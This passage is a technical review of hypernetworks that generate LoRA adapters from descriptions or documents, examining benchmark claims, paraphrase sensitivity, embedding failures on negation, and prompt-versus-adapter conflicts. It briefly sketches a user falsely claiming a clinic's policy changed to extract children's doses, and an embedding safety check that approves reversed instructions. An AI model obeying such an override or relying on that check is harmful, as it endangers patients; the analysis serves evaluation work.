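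The reported gain on HumanEval, from 32.3% to 64.1%, probably compares scores based on different numbers of attempts. The 64.1% counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. With one attempt, the generated adapter scored 32.7%, so if the base model's 32.3% is also a one-attempt score, the one-attempt gain is 0.4 points. The system also takes a batch of questions as input rather than a description, so its results show what a generator can infer from examples of the task.

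LoRAGen, which does use descriptions, scored 96.0% on seven familiar tasks, close to the 96.2% that Huang and colleagues report for task-trained adapters. But a plain average of trained adapters' weights scored 95.8% on the same tasks without any description, so this test can hardly show whether the descriptions help.

On six unseen tasks, LoRAGen raised the average score from 34.7% to 40.2%, while adapters trained on those tasks averaged 96.0%. LoRAGen's gain of 5.5 points was therefore 9% of the trained adapters' gain of 61.3. Text-to-LoRA gained only half a point, but Huang and colleagues used the version that copies trained adapters, which is the weaker of its two training methods. LoRAGen's results can't be compared directly with Text-to-LoRA's earlier results on Mistral because the base models and tasks are different. They do show that a generator can match trained adapters almost exactly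 on familiar tasks and still recover very little of their benefit on new ones.

### Generalization or memorization

This difference raises the question of whether generators learn a general relationship between text and weights or mostly reproduce the adapters they trained on. Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) proposed one way to tell in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*. Their generator predicts the weights a small network would reach through training. For each test run, they held back 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the network's weights) and checked whether the generated weights were closer to one of these or to one of the millions of checkpoints in the training set. A prediction closer to the held-back checkpoints suggests that the generator learned something about how training proceeds. Peebles and colleagues speculate that the generator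 generalized less well on handwritten digits because that dataset had about a fifth as many training runs as the others.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four weight generators in *Generative Modeling of Weights* and found that the generated weights were either replicas of training checkpoints or, at best, simple interpolations between them. None of the four was better at producing new, accurate models than adding noise to existing weights or averaging them. Data augmentation and changes to the generators' design did not fix the problem.

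All four methods learn from finished checkpoints, as Drag-and-Drop LLMs and LoRAGen do. Liang and colleagues argue that their generator is not memorizing, because its adapters outperform the ones it trained on. But their main comparison is with the average accuracy of those training adapters, and an adapter made by averaging the training adapters' weights could also outperform most of them. In Huang and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, the weight average scored 70.0%, compared with 68.8% for the base model and 69.2% for Text-to-LoRA. A weight average takes little compute to make and would be a useful baseline for any generator.

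The gains in Drag-and-Drop LLMs also depend heavily on the number of training datasets. With six, the generated adapters beat the training adapters by 12.1 points on the remaining dataset. With three, the average gain on the other four was 0.8 points, and with two it was slightly negative.

The supervised version of Text-to-LoRA is trained without example adapters, so it can't copy them. It could still respond to an unfamiliar description by blending the adapters it would generate for the most similar training tasks. Charakorn and colleagues found that scores on unseen tasks improve as the number of training tasks increases, and The Decoder reports that performance depends on how closely a new task resembles the training tasks. Both findings are consistent with blending, but also with real generalization that improves with more data.

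Blending the adapters of similar training tasks may be good enough for a new science quiz. But it would fail on a description that combines familiar elements in a new way, such as "answer science questions but leave the chemistry ones blank". The nearest training tasks all reward answering, so the blended adapter would answer the chemistry questions too, and an ordinary science benchmark would count those answers as correct.

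### How much of a document reaches the adapter

Doc-to-LoRA has a harder task, because the correct answers are in the text used to generate the adapter, and the base model often doesn't know them. Charakorn and colleagues tested the small model gemma-2-2b-it with either a generated adapter or the text in its prompt. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second.

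Results on longer documents were mixed. The adapter reached about 86% of the prompted score on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 48% on MultiFieldQA and 54% on QASPER, which asks about research papers. The prompted scores on the last two were low, at 0.39 and 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the adapter's scores were about 0.19 and 0.21. Some of these documents run to 32,000 tokens, while the longest training text had 2,344.

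Percentages of the prompted score also slightly overstate the adapter's effect, because the base model can answer some questions without the text. On SQuAD, recall (the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response) was 0.185 with no text, 0.740 with the adapter and 0.886 with the text in the prompt. The adapter therefore raised recall by 0.555, which is 79% of the 0.701 gain from putting the text in the prompt. The overstatement could be larger for 2WikiMultihopQA, since its questions draw on Wikipedia and the model probably knew some of the answers already.

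The generator is not the only cause of the losses on long documents. Ordinary context distillation with 25 generated practice questions took about seven minutes per document and did about as well, scoring 53% on MultiFieldQA and 48% on QASPER. Distillation on the exact test question reached 104% and 95%, but that requires knowing the question in advance, so the adapter only has to store one answer instead of the whole document. A larger adapter helps somewhat. In a separate comparison, doubling the rank from 8 to 16 raised the SQuAD result from 81% to 90% of the prompted score but made no real difference on ROPES, a test of reasoning from background passages.

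The choice of base model can matter even more. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, all the methods that store a long document in weights scored about the same as the model with no document, and Charakorn and colleagues do not explain why. So an operator who has seen a generator work well on one base model has little assurance that a generator trained the same way will work on another. Even where an adapter retains half of a long policy's benefit, the average score does not show which clauses are missing.

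### Correcting the base model's tendencies

*Can we compress backpropagation into a model?* (Cohen and Shapira, 2026) reports the broadest test of descriptions so far. Cohen and Shapira trained a generator, which they call a meta-model, on thousands of tasks, each paired with an adapter produced by ordinary training. For each of 75 public benchmarks, they then gave the generator a one-paragraph description and applied the resulting update to Qwen3.5-2B. The updated model scored higher than the original model with the paragraph in its prompt on 59 benchmarks, lower on 8, and within a few points on the other 8. On 44 of the 59, the gain exceeded a 95% confidence interval.

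In a second comparison, the meta-model and a LoRA training run each received the same 16 labeled examples per benchmark. The meta-model's update performed better than the trained LoRA adapter on 24 benchmarks, worse on 14, and about the same on the other 37. Because the meta-model had the examples, this result shows that it can replace a short training run, but not that it understands descriptions. Sixteen examples are also very few for ordinary training.

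The base model has tendencies that interfere with a task, such as favoring one option or label or giving long responses. Cohen and Shapira think the updates work because the meta-model identifies these tendencies from the description and writes an update that reduces them.

Their largest gain fits this account well. ComVE presents two sentences and asks which one goes against common sense. The base model scored 50.0%, exactly what it would get on a balanced test by always choosing the same position, and the update raised this to 91.1%. Suppose the content of the sentences gives the model evidence s in favor of option A, and the model also has a fixed preference b for A. It chooses A when

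s + b > 0

If a model's fixed preference for option A outweighs its evidence about the answer on every question, it always chooses A and scores 50%, even if that evidence points to the correct option 91% of the time. An update that cancels the preference raises the score to 91% without improving the model's common sense. Putting as many worked examples in the prompt as would fit raised the score only to 51.2%, so if such a preference explains the low score, prompting can't easily override it.

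The losses partly fit this account as well. Two of the eight were on NQ-open and WebQuestions, which ask for facts, and correcting a bad tendency can't supply a fact the model lacks. But some of the gains may have come from skills the meta-model learned in training, since some of its training tasks came from the same datasets as the benchmarks. Cohen and Shapira did remove the overlapping test items. Their main comparison also has no shared adapter, so it can't separate tendencies that the description helped to identify from ones that any update would correct. One way to test the account would be to measure how often the base model picks each option, subtract that preference directly and see how much of the gain appears without an adapter.

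Three of the other losses matter for safety. Scores fell on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful text, on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. The correct answer to those BBQ questions is that there isn't enough information, and the wrong answers usually rely on a stereotype. An update that makes a model commit to an answer would raise its scores on most multiple-choice tests but lower them on these questions.

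Cohen and Shapira compare their results with an edit described in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), in which the language model GPT-6 Astra directly changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, about 93% of the model's responses reached the length limit without a final answer, often because the reasoning had fallen into a loop. Afterwards, about 33% did. The model had already correctly solved nearly all the problems it finished, so the whole gain came from finishing more of them. The same edit tripled its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, although nobody had given the model a new instruction or taught it to follow one.

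### What accuracy shows about faithfulness

A benchmark score is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that following the description raises the score. Answer format is the most common alternative explanation for a higher score, and Abdalla and colleagues' experiments on culture show how much it can matter. They trained generators on questions and answers from Reddit forums such as r/AskFrance, with descriptions of each culture that included commands like "Write like a German". They then tested the adapted models on CulturalBench, which asks factual questions about customs in an easy multiple-choice version and a hard version that turns each question into four true-or-false statements.

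When the descriptions covered world regions, Text-to-LoRA raised the score on the easy, multiple-choice version of the test from 55.9% to 64.2% but lowered the score on the hard version from 32.4% to 25.4%. Both versions ask the same questions, so a model that had learned more about the cultures should have improved on both. With descriptions of countries, the shared adapter similarly gained 9.5 points on the easy version and lost 3.6 on the hard one. Testing only on the easy version would have made both methods appear to work.

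Zhyper improved on both versions, by 12.9 and 5.6 points with country descriptions, so format can't explain all of its gain. But when Abdalla and colleagues replaced the descriptions with an arbitrary code for each country in the training data, the scores for those countries stayed within 0.2 points, so the text was serving as a label that identified which country's data to use. For countries outside the training data, which have no such code, Zhyper scored 67.8% and 36.3%, compared with 64.9% and 29.1% for the shared adapter. This is some of the better evidence that a generator uses the content of a description. However, the test measures knowledge of customs, not whether the model writes like a German, which is what the description specified.

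The choice of metric can also hide missing content. On SQuAD with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Generative Adapter had a higher F1 score than the base model with the passage in its prompt (0.632 against 0.519), but much lower recall (0.643 against 0.919). F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the response's words that are correct, so Generative Adapter's short responses helped its score.

A bigger limitation is that the tests almost never cover the parts of a description that matter most in a policy, such as inputs the model should refuse, exceptions to a general rule and limits on what it may say. Benchmarks like these score the model on giving the one correct answer to each question. Compliance2LoRA differs in that its tests concern safety policies. The skill files that *Parametric Skills* converts can also contain conditions and warnings, but a model could complete most tasks by following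 the steps and ignoring both.

Ignoring an exception in the description would barely lower an adapter's average accuracy. Suppose a description tells a model to answer questions about medicines but refuse any about doses for children, and 2% of the test questions are about children's doses. An adapter that ignores the exception loses at most two percentage points, which is no more than the difference between Text-to-LoRA and an adapter with no description. It loses nothing if the test has no questions about children's doses. If the test has such questions and gives credit for answering them, the adapter will score higher than one that refuses as instructed.

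A better test would use pairs of descriptions that differ in one clause, such as "never state a dose" and "always state a dose", and score the model only on inputs where that clause changes the correct response. A shared adapter responds the same way under both, so it could satisfy at most one description in each pair. A score above 50% would therefore show that the generator used the text of the description.

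## What happens when the description is reworded

A generator can respond too much or too little when someone edits its description. "Refuse questions about doses for children" and "If someone asks about a dose for a child, refuse" set the same rule. If the generator produces models that behave differently for the two, it is responding too much, which is called paraphrase sensitivity. It is responding too little if someone inserts a "not", lowers an age limit or adds an exception, and the adapted model behaves as before. A test for one problem can easily miss the other. For example, a generator that ignored its description altogether would pass a test for paraphrase sensitivity.

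As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a generator several paraphrases of one description and reported how much the adapted model's behavior varies. The closest evidence comes from tests that give a generator a description of the wrong task, measurements of text encoders, and studies of reworded prompts.

### Matched, mismatched and random descriptions

Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA scored lower with descriptions that did not fit the benchmark than with ones that did, which suggests that the generator tailors its adapters to the text. Their conference slide reports the direction of this effect but not its size. Their released code also shows that the supervised version of Text-to-LoRA can generate reasonable adapters from random descriptions.

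These findings are compatible if each adapter has one part that depends on the text and another that does not:

ΔW(c) = ΔW̄ + D(c)

Here ΔW̄ is the average update over all descriptions, which includes the generally helpful behaviors, and D(c) is what description c adds to it. With random text, D(c) is arbitrary and may be small, so the adapter should perform roughly like the shared adapter that used no descriptions. A description of some other task really does adjust the adapter, but in an unhelpful direction, so the score falls. Text-to-LoRA scores only slightly higher than the shared adapter, which suggests that D(c) contributes little to most benchmark scores.

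An improved score is weak evidence that the generator received the right description, because the model could improve even if the operator supplied the wrong file.

*Code2LoRA* (2026) measures D(c) more directly, although its inputs are code repositories and not descriptions. It subtracts the average from each of 52 generated adapters and compares what is left. The cosine similarities between pairs range from −1 to +1, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The paper correctly concludes that the adapters have not collapsed into a single average. But the mean square of the cosines is 0.94² + 0.01², or about 0.88, and the maximum is 1, so most of them must be close to +1 or −1. The 52 adapters must therefore lie close to a single line through the average, and most of the difference between two repositories' adapters is in their position on that line. A policy generator with the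 same property would express most differences between policies along a single dimension. Policies may well vary in more ways than repositories do, but nobody seems to have checked.

The Decoder describes an example in which the description's wording changed how the model reasoned about a sheep-counting word problem from the math benchmark GSM8K. The base model got it wrong, and so did an adapter generated from a vague description. Adapters generated from two precise descriptions both reached the correct answer, but by different calculations. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* treats this kind of variation as an advantage, because a user can phrase the description to emphasize reasoning or format.

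Sensitivity to wording is an advantage when the user asked for the difference. Someone who writes "work through the data step by step" has requested a method, but someone who happens to write "carefully" instead of "closely" has not, and would be surprised to get a different one. On a math problem, the change is harmless as long as both methods work. With a rule about medicines, one phrasing might lead to a plain refusal and another to a refusal that mentions the dose in passing. The Decoder also lists sensitivity to wording among the system's limitations, but doesn't quantify it.

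Benchmark averages can hide the effect of rewording a description. When Abdalla and colleagues reran Text-to-LoRA, they used three descriptions for each benchmark and averaged the results. Three descriptions that score 66% each have the same average as three that score 56%, 66% and 76%, but the difference matters a lot to a developer who writes only one description.

### Why a generator inherits its encoder's weaknesses

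Since Text-to-LoRA's adapters depend only on the description's embedding, two descriptions with similar embeddings can produce adapters that are only so far apart:

‖ΔW(c) − ΔW(c′)‖ ≤ L · ‖e(c) − e(c′)‖

In this formula e(c) is the embedding of description c, and L is a constant that depends on the generator. The bound follows from how the network works. A linear layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, and common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch distances at all. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the layers gives a limit for A and B. The limit carries over to their product, because

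‖BA − B′A′‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖A − A′‖ + ‖B − B′‖ · ‖A′‖

and the sizes of A and B are themselves bounded.

A measured example shows how tight this can be. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that compares the embeddings of an original instruction and a rewritten one. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence beginning with "Administer" had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is

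‖e − e′‖ = √(2 − 2 cos) = √(2 − 1.9216) = 0.28

The least similar of the 15 faithful rewrites in the same audit had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to the original, a distance of 0.51. That rewrite moved the embedding almost twice as far as the reversal did.

Suppose a generator used this encoder and had to change the weights by an amount m to get from "withhold" to "administer". It would need an L of at least m/0.28, or 3.6m. If it were equally steep in every direction, the harmless rewrite would change the weights by 1.8m, which is more than the reversal does. A flatter generator would change the weights less for the rewrite, but it could no longer change them by m for the reversal. Since no single constant solves both problems, the generator has to be steep in directions that change the meaning and flat in directions that change only the style.

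The bound does not rule this out, since it only limits how much the weights can change. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. For example, it might change whether a model refuses or answers if the two were almost equally likely. Under the inequality, the generator must be more sensitive to small differences in its input to separate descriptions that the encoder places close together, and it will learn to do so only if its training rewards this.

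### Negation, quantities and exceptions in embeddings

The safety check that Frias audited was meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, using a cosine similarity below 0.60 as the trigger. It failed to flag 56 edits that changed the meaning, because their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. At 0.9997 the distance is about 0.024, so a generator would have to be more than ten times as steep there as in the study drug example.

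Frias also used AUROC to measure how well the similarity score separates each kind of harmful edit from faithful rewrites. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful edit has a lower similarity score than a randomly chosen faithful rewrite. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the harmful edits tend to have higher similarity scores than the faithful rewrites.

| Kind of edit | First set of texts | Separately written texts |
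|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation scored close to chance, although it is reputed to be the most difficult change. Scores were much worse for changes to obligations and quantities, and safety policies contain many of both. Deleting a constraint, the change in the table most similar to dropping an exception, also scored close to chance.

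In all 180 cases Frias compared, a natural reversal of an instruction moved the embedding less than a full restatement did. The main reason is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words and restate it by changing nearly all of them. In these texts, the words shared with the original made up about 72% of all the words in either text for a natural reversal, and about 6% for a full restatement.

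However, much of that result comes from the number of words changed. When Frias held word overlap constant, reversals moved the embedding more than faithful rewrites did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoder setups then distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. An encoder from the gte family, which includes Text-to-LoRA's encoder, reached 0.815 on one of the two tasks. Each category has only ten pairs, so the exact figures could easily shift.

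Other work also finds that results depend heavily on the encoder. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a sentence encoder, in which a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", but 0.98 to its negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with harmlessly altered ones across several encoders. Some encoders separate the two groups well and others hardly at all, and the separation gets weaker as sentences get longer. This suggests that a negation may be especially hard to detect in a policy of several pages, where one "not" is a tiny part of the text. Pathmanathan and Huang avoid some of this problem by giving each safety policy its own embedding. However, the model in their system receives policy information only through the embedding, so it cannot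 recover anything the embedding loses.

Two embeddings can be close together and still encode a difference in meaning. Cosine similarity reduces the comparison to a single number, but a generator receives all the numbers in an embedding and can use any of them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines this for models that match text to images. The difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" was about 31% as long as an embedding, and it pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. A generator could learn to respond strongly to such a direction. The paper concludes that the embedding contains the negation and that the failure comes from using a similarity score to retrieve it.

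Most encoders store the difference faintly, so "blind spot" is a little too strong. Whether the generator picks it up depends on the generator's training. A developer could also make the difference larger. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on sets of three sentences, written by a language model, to separate negated and hedged statements from plain ones. Nobody appears to have built an adapter generator on such an encoder.

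### Generators that use every token

Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE give their generators the base model's activations for the text instead of a single embedding. The earlier *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) also gives its generator a separate vector for each token of the instruction, taken from an encoder derived from the language model. This should help with small edits, because a changed number or an added "not" has its own token and activations, and the generator doesn't have to recover it from an average over the whole text.

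No published work seems to compare how the two kinds of generator handle rewording, so the advantage is a reasonable guess. Token activations also change with every harmless rewording, which gives the generator more ways to respond too much.

Doc-to-LoRA is trained to imitate the prompted base model, so if that model behaves differently under two phrasings of the same rule, a perfect imitation will too. It shouldn't be expected to be less sensitive to rewording than the prompted model, except by accident or through errors in the imitation.

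### How much rewording affects ordinary prompts

The prompted model is also the fair standard of comparison for any generator, and it is far from stable. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words and changed only how they phrased the requirement. A program counted the words, so the scoring left no room for interpretation. These are the averages for nine models:

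| Wording of the requirement | Answers with the exact length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

All four sentences require the same thing. Zhan and colleagues summarize such results by the mean (43.4% here), the score for the worst wording (33.8%) and the gap between best and worst (21.1 points). Negative phrasing explains only part of the gap, since moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the score nearly as much. In a larger comparison of eleven models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain instruction, despite its two negatives.

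Rewording affected strong models too. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eleven under the plain wording and fifth under "Use no word count except N". Exact word counts are unusually hard for language models, so compliance with an easier rule, such as answering in French, would probably depend much less on the wording. Still, a generated adapter might improve on the prompt even if its compliance varied by ten points across paraphrases.

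Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction for each training run. Choi then tested the models with paraphrases of the instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the scores. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by about 54% to 71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, which was less sensitive to begin with, the change was not distinguishable from zero.

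A model whose weights already contain the task depends less on the instruction, which would explain the reduced sensitivity to rewording in the smaller models. But every instruction in Choi's test asks for the same task, so a model that ignored the instruction would get a perfect score. It might keep judging relevance the same way after someone changed the definition of "relevant".

### Training on several descriptions for each task

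The same trade-off appears in generators. Text-to-LoRA is trained on 128 interchangeable descriptions per task, which should make its output more consistent when a description is paraphrased, but also make it more likely to miss a small edit that changes the meaning. Adding more paraphrases would probably strengthen both effects.

One remedy is to train the generator on a rule along with several paraphrases that have the same correct responses and several one-word edits that have different correct responses to the same inputs. The generator would then have to distinguish the edits from the original rule to reduce its loss. Writing the correct responses takes the most work. A prompted model could reduce that work, but it may misapply the exceptions that the training is supposed to teach.

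### A test with paraphrases and edits

A useful test measures both problems on the same inputs. The following example uses invented numbers throughout. The rule is "Answer questions about medicines, but refuse any about doses for children under 12", and the test has 200 questions in five groups of 40:

- doses for children under 6
- doses for children aged 6 to 11
- doses for children under 6, where the user says they are a pharmacist
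- doses for adults
- side effects in children under 12

The rule requires a refusal in the first three groups and an answer in the last two. Suppose the generated adapter and the prompted base model both respond correctly to 90% of the questions in each group when given the original wording.

The tester then writes five paraphrases. With the adapter, the share of correct responses is 90%, 88%, 91%, 89% and 87%. With the paraphrases in the prompt, it is 92%, 80%, 94%, 86% and 73%. On this evidence the adapter is clearly better, with a mean of 89%, a gap of 4 points between best and worst, and a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 85%, 21 points and 8.7 points for the prompted model.

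Next come five edits that change the meaning. Each one changes the correct response for some of the questions, and only those questions count. The response to an edit is

R = p_after − p_before

where p is the share of the affected questions that get the response the edited rule requires. Before the edit, p is 10%, because the model follows the original rule 90% of the time. A model that follows the edited rule perfectly would therefore score 90 points, and one that ignores the edit would score zero.

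| Edit to the rule | Questions affected | R, adapter | R, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "but refuse any" becomes "including any" | 120 | 35 | 80 |
| "under 12" becomes "under 6" | 40 | 5 | 70 |
| Adds "unless the user is a pharmacist" | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Deletes "for children under 12" | 40 | 30 | 75 |
| "doses" becomes "side effects" | 160 | 55 | 80 |
| Average | – | 25 | 74 |

The invented adapter stays steady when the description is reworded because it follows the general topic and misses most of the detail. It responds best to a change of subject and hardly at all to a new number or exception. Its 5 points for the age limit are two questions out of 40, which could easily be chance. A developer who tested only paraphrases would have chosen the adapter and then found that editing the policy had very little effect.

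Paraphrases need to be written carefully, because a rewording that subtly changes the rule would penalize a generator for correctly producing different parameters. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken-style commands, uses two filters. A separate language model compares each candidate with the original command, and the embeddings of the two must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.55. The embedding filter removes off-topic sentences, but a reversal such as "administer the study drug" would pass it easily, so the language model has to catch reversals. For a safety policy, a person who knows the subject should probably check the paraphrases as well.

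The scoring method can also change the result. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning seemed to make an 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to wording when it wrote its answers freely. The increase did not appear when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, even though more than 99.8% of the free answers were valid. Testers should therefore score the model's answers in the form that people will use.

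Testers also need to know how much the results vary when the description stays the same. The Text-to-LoRA code comes with a warning that scores differ slightly from run to run because the software that serves the adapters is not fully deterministic. Running the original description several times gives a baseline for that noise. With a generator such as LoRAGen, which starts from random numbers, testers should also use the same set of random seeds for every wording, or differences between seeds will look like paraphrase sensitivity.

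## Conflicts with the base model, side effects and combined descriptions

An adapter adds to the base model's weights without removing anything, so everything the model learned in pretraining is still there. When a description contradicts some of it, the adapter has to change the model's output enough to outweigh what the base model would otherwise produce. The adapter also stays active on all other inputs, including those unrelated to its description.

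### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, studied such contradictions using the generators that Sakana AI released for Doc-to-LoRA. They wrote short documents containing false statements, for example that France had moved its capital to Lyon, and generated an adapter from each one. They then asked the adapted model about each statement without showing it the document. The model often still gave the original answer, such as "Paris".

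Their explanation concerns the size of the adapter's effect. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and favors the token with the highest one. Let ℓ be the base model's scores and ℓ′ the scores with the adapter attached. The base model's preference for the old answer is the prior margin:

Δ_prior = ℓ(old) − ℓ(new)

The adapter margin is how far the adapter shifts the scores toward the new answer:

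Δ_adapter = [ℓ′(new) − ℓ(new)] − [ℓ′(old) − ℓ(old)]

The model gives the document's answer when the adapter's margin in favor of that answer (Δ_adapter) is larger than the base model's margin against it (Δ_prior). Suppose the document's answer is Lyon, but the base model scores Paris at 12 and Lyon at 7, a prior margin of 5. If the adapter raises Lyon by 3 and lowers Paris by 1, the adapter margin is 4. Paris still leads by 11 to 10, even though the adapter moved both scores in the right direction.

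Cheng and colleagues think generators produce adapters that are too weak because of how the generators are trained. Most training documents contain facts that are new to the model, so the prior margin is small and a modest shift is enough. The training loss does not teach the generator to write a stronger adapter for a document that contradicts a firmly established fact.

KID-Bench measures the effect with 489 questions: 245 ask about invented companies, people and treaties; 50 require the model to combine a new fact with one it already knows; and 194 contradict something it learned. An adapted version of Gemma-2B, a small model, answered 96.7% of the questions about invented facts correctly. On the contradictions, it gave the document's answer 57.8% of the time when the contradicted fact was lightly established, 55.7% when it was moderately established, and 46.4% when it was among the most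 basic, such as the chemical formula of water.

The researchers assigned questions to those three groups by their own judgment, and with only 60 to 70 questions in each, the differences between them could be chance. A better test sorts the questions by the probability the base model gives to the true answer. When Cheng and colleagues did this with all 194 questions, the success rate fell from 68% in the quarter with the weakest priors to 16% in the quarter with the strongest. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the rate stayed between 55% and 59% for most questions and dropped to 19% for those with the strongest priors. That last group has only 16 questions, so the drop is less certain.

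The base model's probability for the true answer predicts the failures much better than the answer's frequency in ordinary text does, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated. An operator would therefore have to query the base model to find out which parts of a document are likely to fail.

Cheng and colleagues also measured both margins directly and found that the inequality predicted the outcome on all 194 questions. They consider this their strongest validation, but it's close to guaranteed. Subtracting one margin from the other gives

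Δ_adapter − Δ_prior = ℓ′(new) − ℓ′(old)

so the inequality is just another way of writing that the adapted model scores the new answer above the old one. The same measurements did correct part of the theory. The paper first describes the adapter margin as roughly constant, but its standard deviation turned out to be 1.6 times its mean. The revised claim is that the adapter margin does not depend on the prior margin for the same question, which is all the explanation needs.

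The size of the problem also depends on which questions are asked. On 500 questions from CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts for testing model editing, the unmodified adapter succeeded 92.8% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the base model's weak priors on those questions.

### Strengthening the adapter

If the adapter's effect has the right direction but is too small, multiplying the adapter by a constant should help. In the Paris example, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the adapter margin from 4 to about 6, and the model would answer "Lyon". Cheng and colleagues' first method, Selective Layer Boosting, scales the adapter in selected layers without retraining the generator. For each layer, it multiplies the overall size of A by the overall size of B, then scales the adapter by 1.75 in the quarter of the layers with the highest results.

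The effect of boosting the adapter depends on which layers are boosted. On 30 of the hardest contradictions, the unmodified adapter succeeded 23% of the time. Boosting the largest quarter of the layers raised the rate to 43%, boosting randomly chosen layers raised it to 31% on average, and boosting the smallest quarter did not change it.

The second method, Conflict-Aware Internalization, first asks the base model the question without an adapter. If the reply contains a phrase such as "I don't know", the system uses the adapter as generated. Otherwise it assumes there may be a conflict and doubles the adapter's strength in a third of the layers. These are the results on Gemma-2B, in percent:

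| Method | Invented facts | Light conflicts | Medium conflicts | Deep conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter as generated | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Selective Layer Boosting | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Conflict-Aware Internalization | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Document in the prompt | 97.6 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

The check in the second method has very little effect because, according to the paper, it triggers the boost on almost every question. In practice, the method applies a somewhat stronger boost nearly everywhere. Selective boosting with a multiplier of 2 and no check reached 68.1% on deep conflicts.

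Adapter strength also varies between generators. The Qwen-4B generator produced adapters about a quarter as large as Gemma's in their most active layers, and succeeded on only 35.6% of the contradictions. A multiplier of 3 raised that to 74.7%. An operator who copied the Gemma setting to Qwen would probably have left many contradictions unresolved.

A small change to the prompt reverses the result in the last row of the table, where the adapter overrode what the model had learned more often than the prompt did. On the 130 medium and deep conflicts, telling Gemma to trust the document over its training raised the prompted model's score from 63.8% to 99.2%, while the boosted adapter scored 76.9%. Without that instruction, Mistral already followed the document in its prompt on 98.3% of the 60 questions tested.

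Cheng and colleagues reply that the user has to know about a conflict to write that instruction, that it must accompany every query, and that an adversary who controls the prompt can remove it. The first objection is weak for a safety policy, because an operator can always add "follow this policy even where it differs from your training". The objection about adversaries is more serious, but it holds only if the adapter keeps working when the prompt contradicts it.

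### When the prompt contradicts the adapter

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, tested that assumption on SHINE, the generator from Liu and colleagues. They took questions that the base model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly and had a language model write two different false answers to each. They stated one false answer in the prompt and used the generator to turn the other into an adapter, so the prompt, the adapter and the base model each supported a different answer. The final set had 3,268 questions.

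| Source of the model's answer | Share of answers | Base model's average probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.10% | 0.842 |
| Adapter | 27.20% | 0.885 |
| Base model | 8.75% | 0.962 |
| None of the three | 6.95% | 0.894 |

The model still gave the true answer mostly where the base model had been very confident in it, which agrees with the findings of Cheng and colleagues. More importantly, the prompt prevailed about twice as often as the adapter.

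This could have happened because the statements in the prompts were more believable. To check, Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false statements for every question and ran the test again. The totals changed little. The model followed the prompt on 1,786 questions, down from 1,866, and the adapter on 989, up from 889. Of the questions where it had first followed the prompt, it followed the prompt again on 70.69%, which meant changing its answer. On 21.86%, it kept its original answer, which now came from the adapter.

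The results were more even where the model had first followed the adapter. It followed the adapter again on 46.34% of those questions and kept its original answer, which was now in the prompt, on 40.27%. Across both groups, the model stuck with the same source about 63% of the time and with the same statement about 28% of the time. The source matters more than the content, but the content still has some influence.

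Operators take a risk when a rule exists only in an adapter. Suppose a clinic converts "never state a dose for a child" into adapter weights and deletes it from the prompt. A user then writes that the clinic has changed its policy and now gives out children's doses. If rules behave like the facts in this test, the model would follow the user's message more often than the clinic's rule.

They may not behave alike, and there are reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Many rules agree with the base model's training, so the adapter and the base model would support the same response, unlike in this test. But developers train chat models to prioritize an operator's instructions in the prompt over a user's. A rule in the weights is not in the prompt, so it may not benefit from that training.

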